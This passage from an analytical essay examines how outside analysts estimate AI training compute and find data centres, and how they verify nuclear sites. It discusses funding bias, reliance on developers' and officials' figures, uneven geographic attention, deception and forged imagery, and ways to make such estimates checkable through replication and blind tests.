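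An institute can easily disclose every funder when it first publishes its work, and Epoch's contract shows why it should refuse any client that forbids this. Disclosure tells readers what bias to look for but doesn't remove it. Spreading the funding across several sources would help more, but most people who would pay for this work have a stake in AI or in a government's policy on it. For example, replacing Moskovitz's money with a ministry's would make Epoch a weaker check on that ministry.

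SemiAnalysis raises a different problem because it makes money by selling numbers that others don't have. Its customers invest based on its work, so it has a strong incentive to be right. But it also has a strong incentive to keep its calculations private, which is why outsiders could not check its count of DeepSeek's chips. The firm could release old estimates in full once they had lost their commercial value. That would come too late for most political disputes, but readers would learn how often the firm had been right.

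### Tips, leaks and the developers' own figures

Even an analyst with unbiased funders and unrestricted pictures may depend on the party under study for information. Epoch relied on DeepSeek for its token count and on Elon Musk for the number of chips at one xAI site. As developers disclose less, analysts have to rely more on leaks and hints, whose origin is harder to trace.

How well a figure supports a claim depends on which way its source would want to exaggerate. Musk has reason to make xAI's clusters sound large, so his figures are weak evidence that xAI had crossed a limit and better evidence that it hadn't. DeepSeek gained attention from a low training cost, so the reverse applies to its figures. If a law imposed heavy obligations on large training runs, every developer near the threshold would have a reason to report a lower number.

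Officials' tips need the same care. A tip can tell an analyst where to look, and what the analyst finds there may still be separate evidence. This happened with the suspicion about the Syrian factory at Hasaka, which a reporter followed up and refuted. The Institute for Science and International Security received its tip about Parchin before it published its pictures, and readers could not tell how much of its interpretation came from the tip.

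Analysts could show how much they rely on a tip or a developer's figure by publishing one estimate with it and one without it. If the conclusion holds only with the tip, readers know it rests mostly on the tipster's word. But people talk to analysts on condition of anonymity, and a visible gap between the two estimates might reveal what a source had said. Analysts may sometimes have to choose between protecting a source and letting readers judge the evidence. If they protect the source, they are asking readers to trust them, much as an intelligence agency does.

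### Where analysts look

The Princeton workshop's organisers, giving their own view and not a consensus of the participants, think the field is biased even when each finding is correct. Money, software and trained people are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. In their account, a typical study starts with a government's worry about an adversary or a tip. Analysts buy images of the site, publish what they see and attract press coverage, which leads to calls for an investigation and then to new questions about the same country. The organisers call this a "selective gaze", a term from earlier academic work.

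Uneven attention can greatly distort comparisons between states. Suppose two states each have ten hidden sites, and analysts find five in the state they watch and one in the other. Every entry in the public record will be true, but it will show five violations against one. Outsiders who look where their government looks will also tend to miss the same sites as its intelligence service, so when both report nothing elsewhere, their agreement adds little evidence.

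The argument fits much of the nuclear record, which is full of work on Iran, North Korea and China. Important exceptions include the Natural Resources Defense Council, which became known for counting American warheads, and *The Washington Post*, which during the 2026 war found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

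The AI record shows almost the opposite pattern for data centres. Only three of the 86 sites in one version of Epoch's hub were in China. Two of the hub's Chinese sites, Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab, together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the 3.6 million or so that the Institute for Progress estimates are in China. Even with a third site twice as large as Bayin Ulanqab, the hub would cover less than 13% of China's capacity, while Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the world's. The two institutes count differently and Epoch keeps adding sites, but these factors can't explain the whole gap. American analysts look mostly at America, probably because the biggest sites and the online permits are there.

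Analysts pay more attention to AI developers that disclose more. DeepSeek publishes far more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so outsiders have been able to question its chip-hours in more detail. Government concern about China probably also adds to the attention on DeepSeek. A rule that punished developers for whatever outsiders could measure would most affect those that disclose the most, and would give the rest a reason to keep withholding information.

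A fixed rule for choosing what to study would reduce the bias. Analysts could commit to covering every site above 100 MW in any country, or draw sites at random from a list. Epoch's threshold already works somewhat like this, but its analysts can apply a rule only to sites they know about, and they know fewer in China. Analysts from more countries would also help. The workshop's organisers point to Brazil, which gives away images from its own satellites and belongs to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But a researcher in China who published the location of an undeclared site would take a much greater personal risk than a colleague in Washington, so the imbalance may last.

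### Deception

Unlike ordinary errors, which differ from one analyst to the next, a successful deception can mislead them all in the same direction. A state that wants to hide a training run can brief the operator, edit the building permit, adjust the electricity statistics and give the press a story. All four sources then support the same false account, and an analyst who counts them as independent makes the mistake in the opening example several times over.

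Evidence is more useful when it is harder to fake. A developer can halve a token count by typing a different number, but hiding a data centre's cooling equipment is expensive. A state could also put fans on an empty hall to look stronger than it is, though a decoy on the scale of Horinger would need convincing substations and traffic too. Analysts can compare evidence that depends on different physics, such as visible fans, roof temperature and power line capacity.

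Fabricated pictures are the newer worry. see.mv's *Satellite firms reportedly restrict access to Middle East imagery* (2026) reports analysts' concern that withholding real images makes it easier for AI-generated ones to spread. The *Post*'s work on US bases shows how analysts can check pictures from an obviously interested party. Iran had published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes. The reporters laid them over older high-resolution pictures from Planet and newer, coarser ones from Copernicus, and concluded that Iran's images looked genuine. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures missing from Iran's set.

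This check works because a forger can't change pictures that other people already have, but it is weaker for small details. With Copernicus's 10-metre pixels, analysts could see that a hangar had gone but not whether somebody had painted a 3-metre antenna in or out. The *Post*'s reporter said that recent Planet images would have given his team full confidence. Withholding real pictures therefore makes forgeries harder to expose when people have the most reason to make them.

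Analysts who explain how they caught one deception also help the next deceiver, which was one of Zegart's worries. They could keep some methods secret, but then nobody else could check those findings. A compromise might be to show the full method to a rival group immediately and publish it a year or two later.

### Making the work checkable

No group is free of all these dependences, so readers need ways to test the work itself. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, open-source evidence has gained acceptance faster in human-rights investigation than in nuclear monitoring, partly because human-rights investigators have guidelines on the quality of sources and different standards of proof for journalism and for courts. Nuclear and AI analysts have no equivalent guidelines or standards that they all follow.

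Publishing the calculation and the data is the practice with the best record. It let critics quickly correct Li's estimate of GPT-5.5 and the accusation against Solar Open 100B. Stating a confidence band also helps, because critics can show that it is wrong, which they can't do if an analyst writes only that a model is "very large".

Replication is most valuable when the group doing it has different funders and uses different inputs from the original analysts. A group that reruns Epoch's code on Epoch's data will find arithmetic mistakes, but it will repeat any error in the data. Few funders pay for replication, and confirming somebody else's number earns little attention. Governments and foundations that already rely on these estimates could set aside part of each grant to pay a competitor to check the results.

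Advance tests would give the clearest measure of analysts' skill. Developers would give a referee the true training compute of several models, analysts would publish estimates with 90% bands, and the referee would then reveal the answers. Suppose a careful group's bands contain the truth 90% of the time and an overconfident group's only 70%. With 5 models, the overconfident group would still get every one right 17% of the time, so the test would not reliably separate the two groups. With 20 models and a pass mark of 17, the careful group would pass about 87% of the time and the overconfident group about 11%.

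Existing tests were not blind, because Epoch and Li already knew the answers when they designed their methods. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 came closer, since Epoch published it before DeepSeek gave a figure, but that is one case. Developers that already publish their compute would be the easiest to recruit for a blind test, but analysts already know those figures, so the test needs models whose compute has not been published.

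Developers who volunteer would probably be the honest ones, so good results on their models would not show how analysts perform when somebody is trying to fool them. To test this, a willing developer could disguise a real training run with false paperwork and a plausible cover story, and let analysts look for it. Outside analysts do not appear to have faced such a test.
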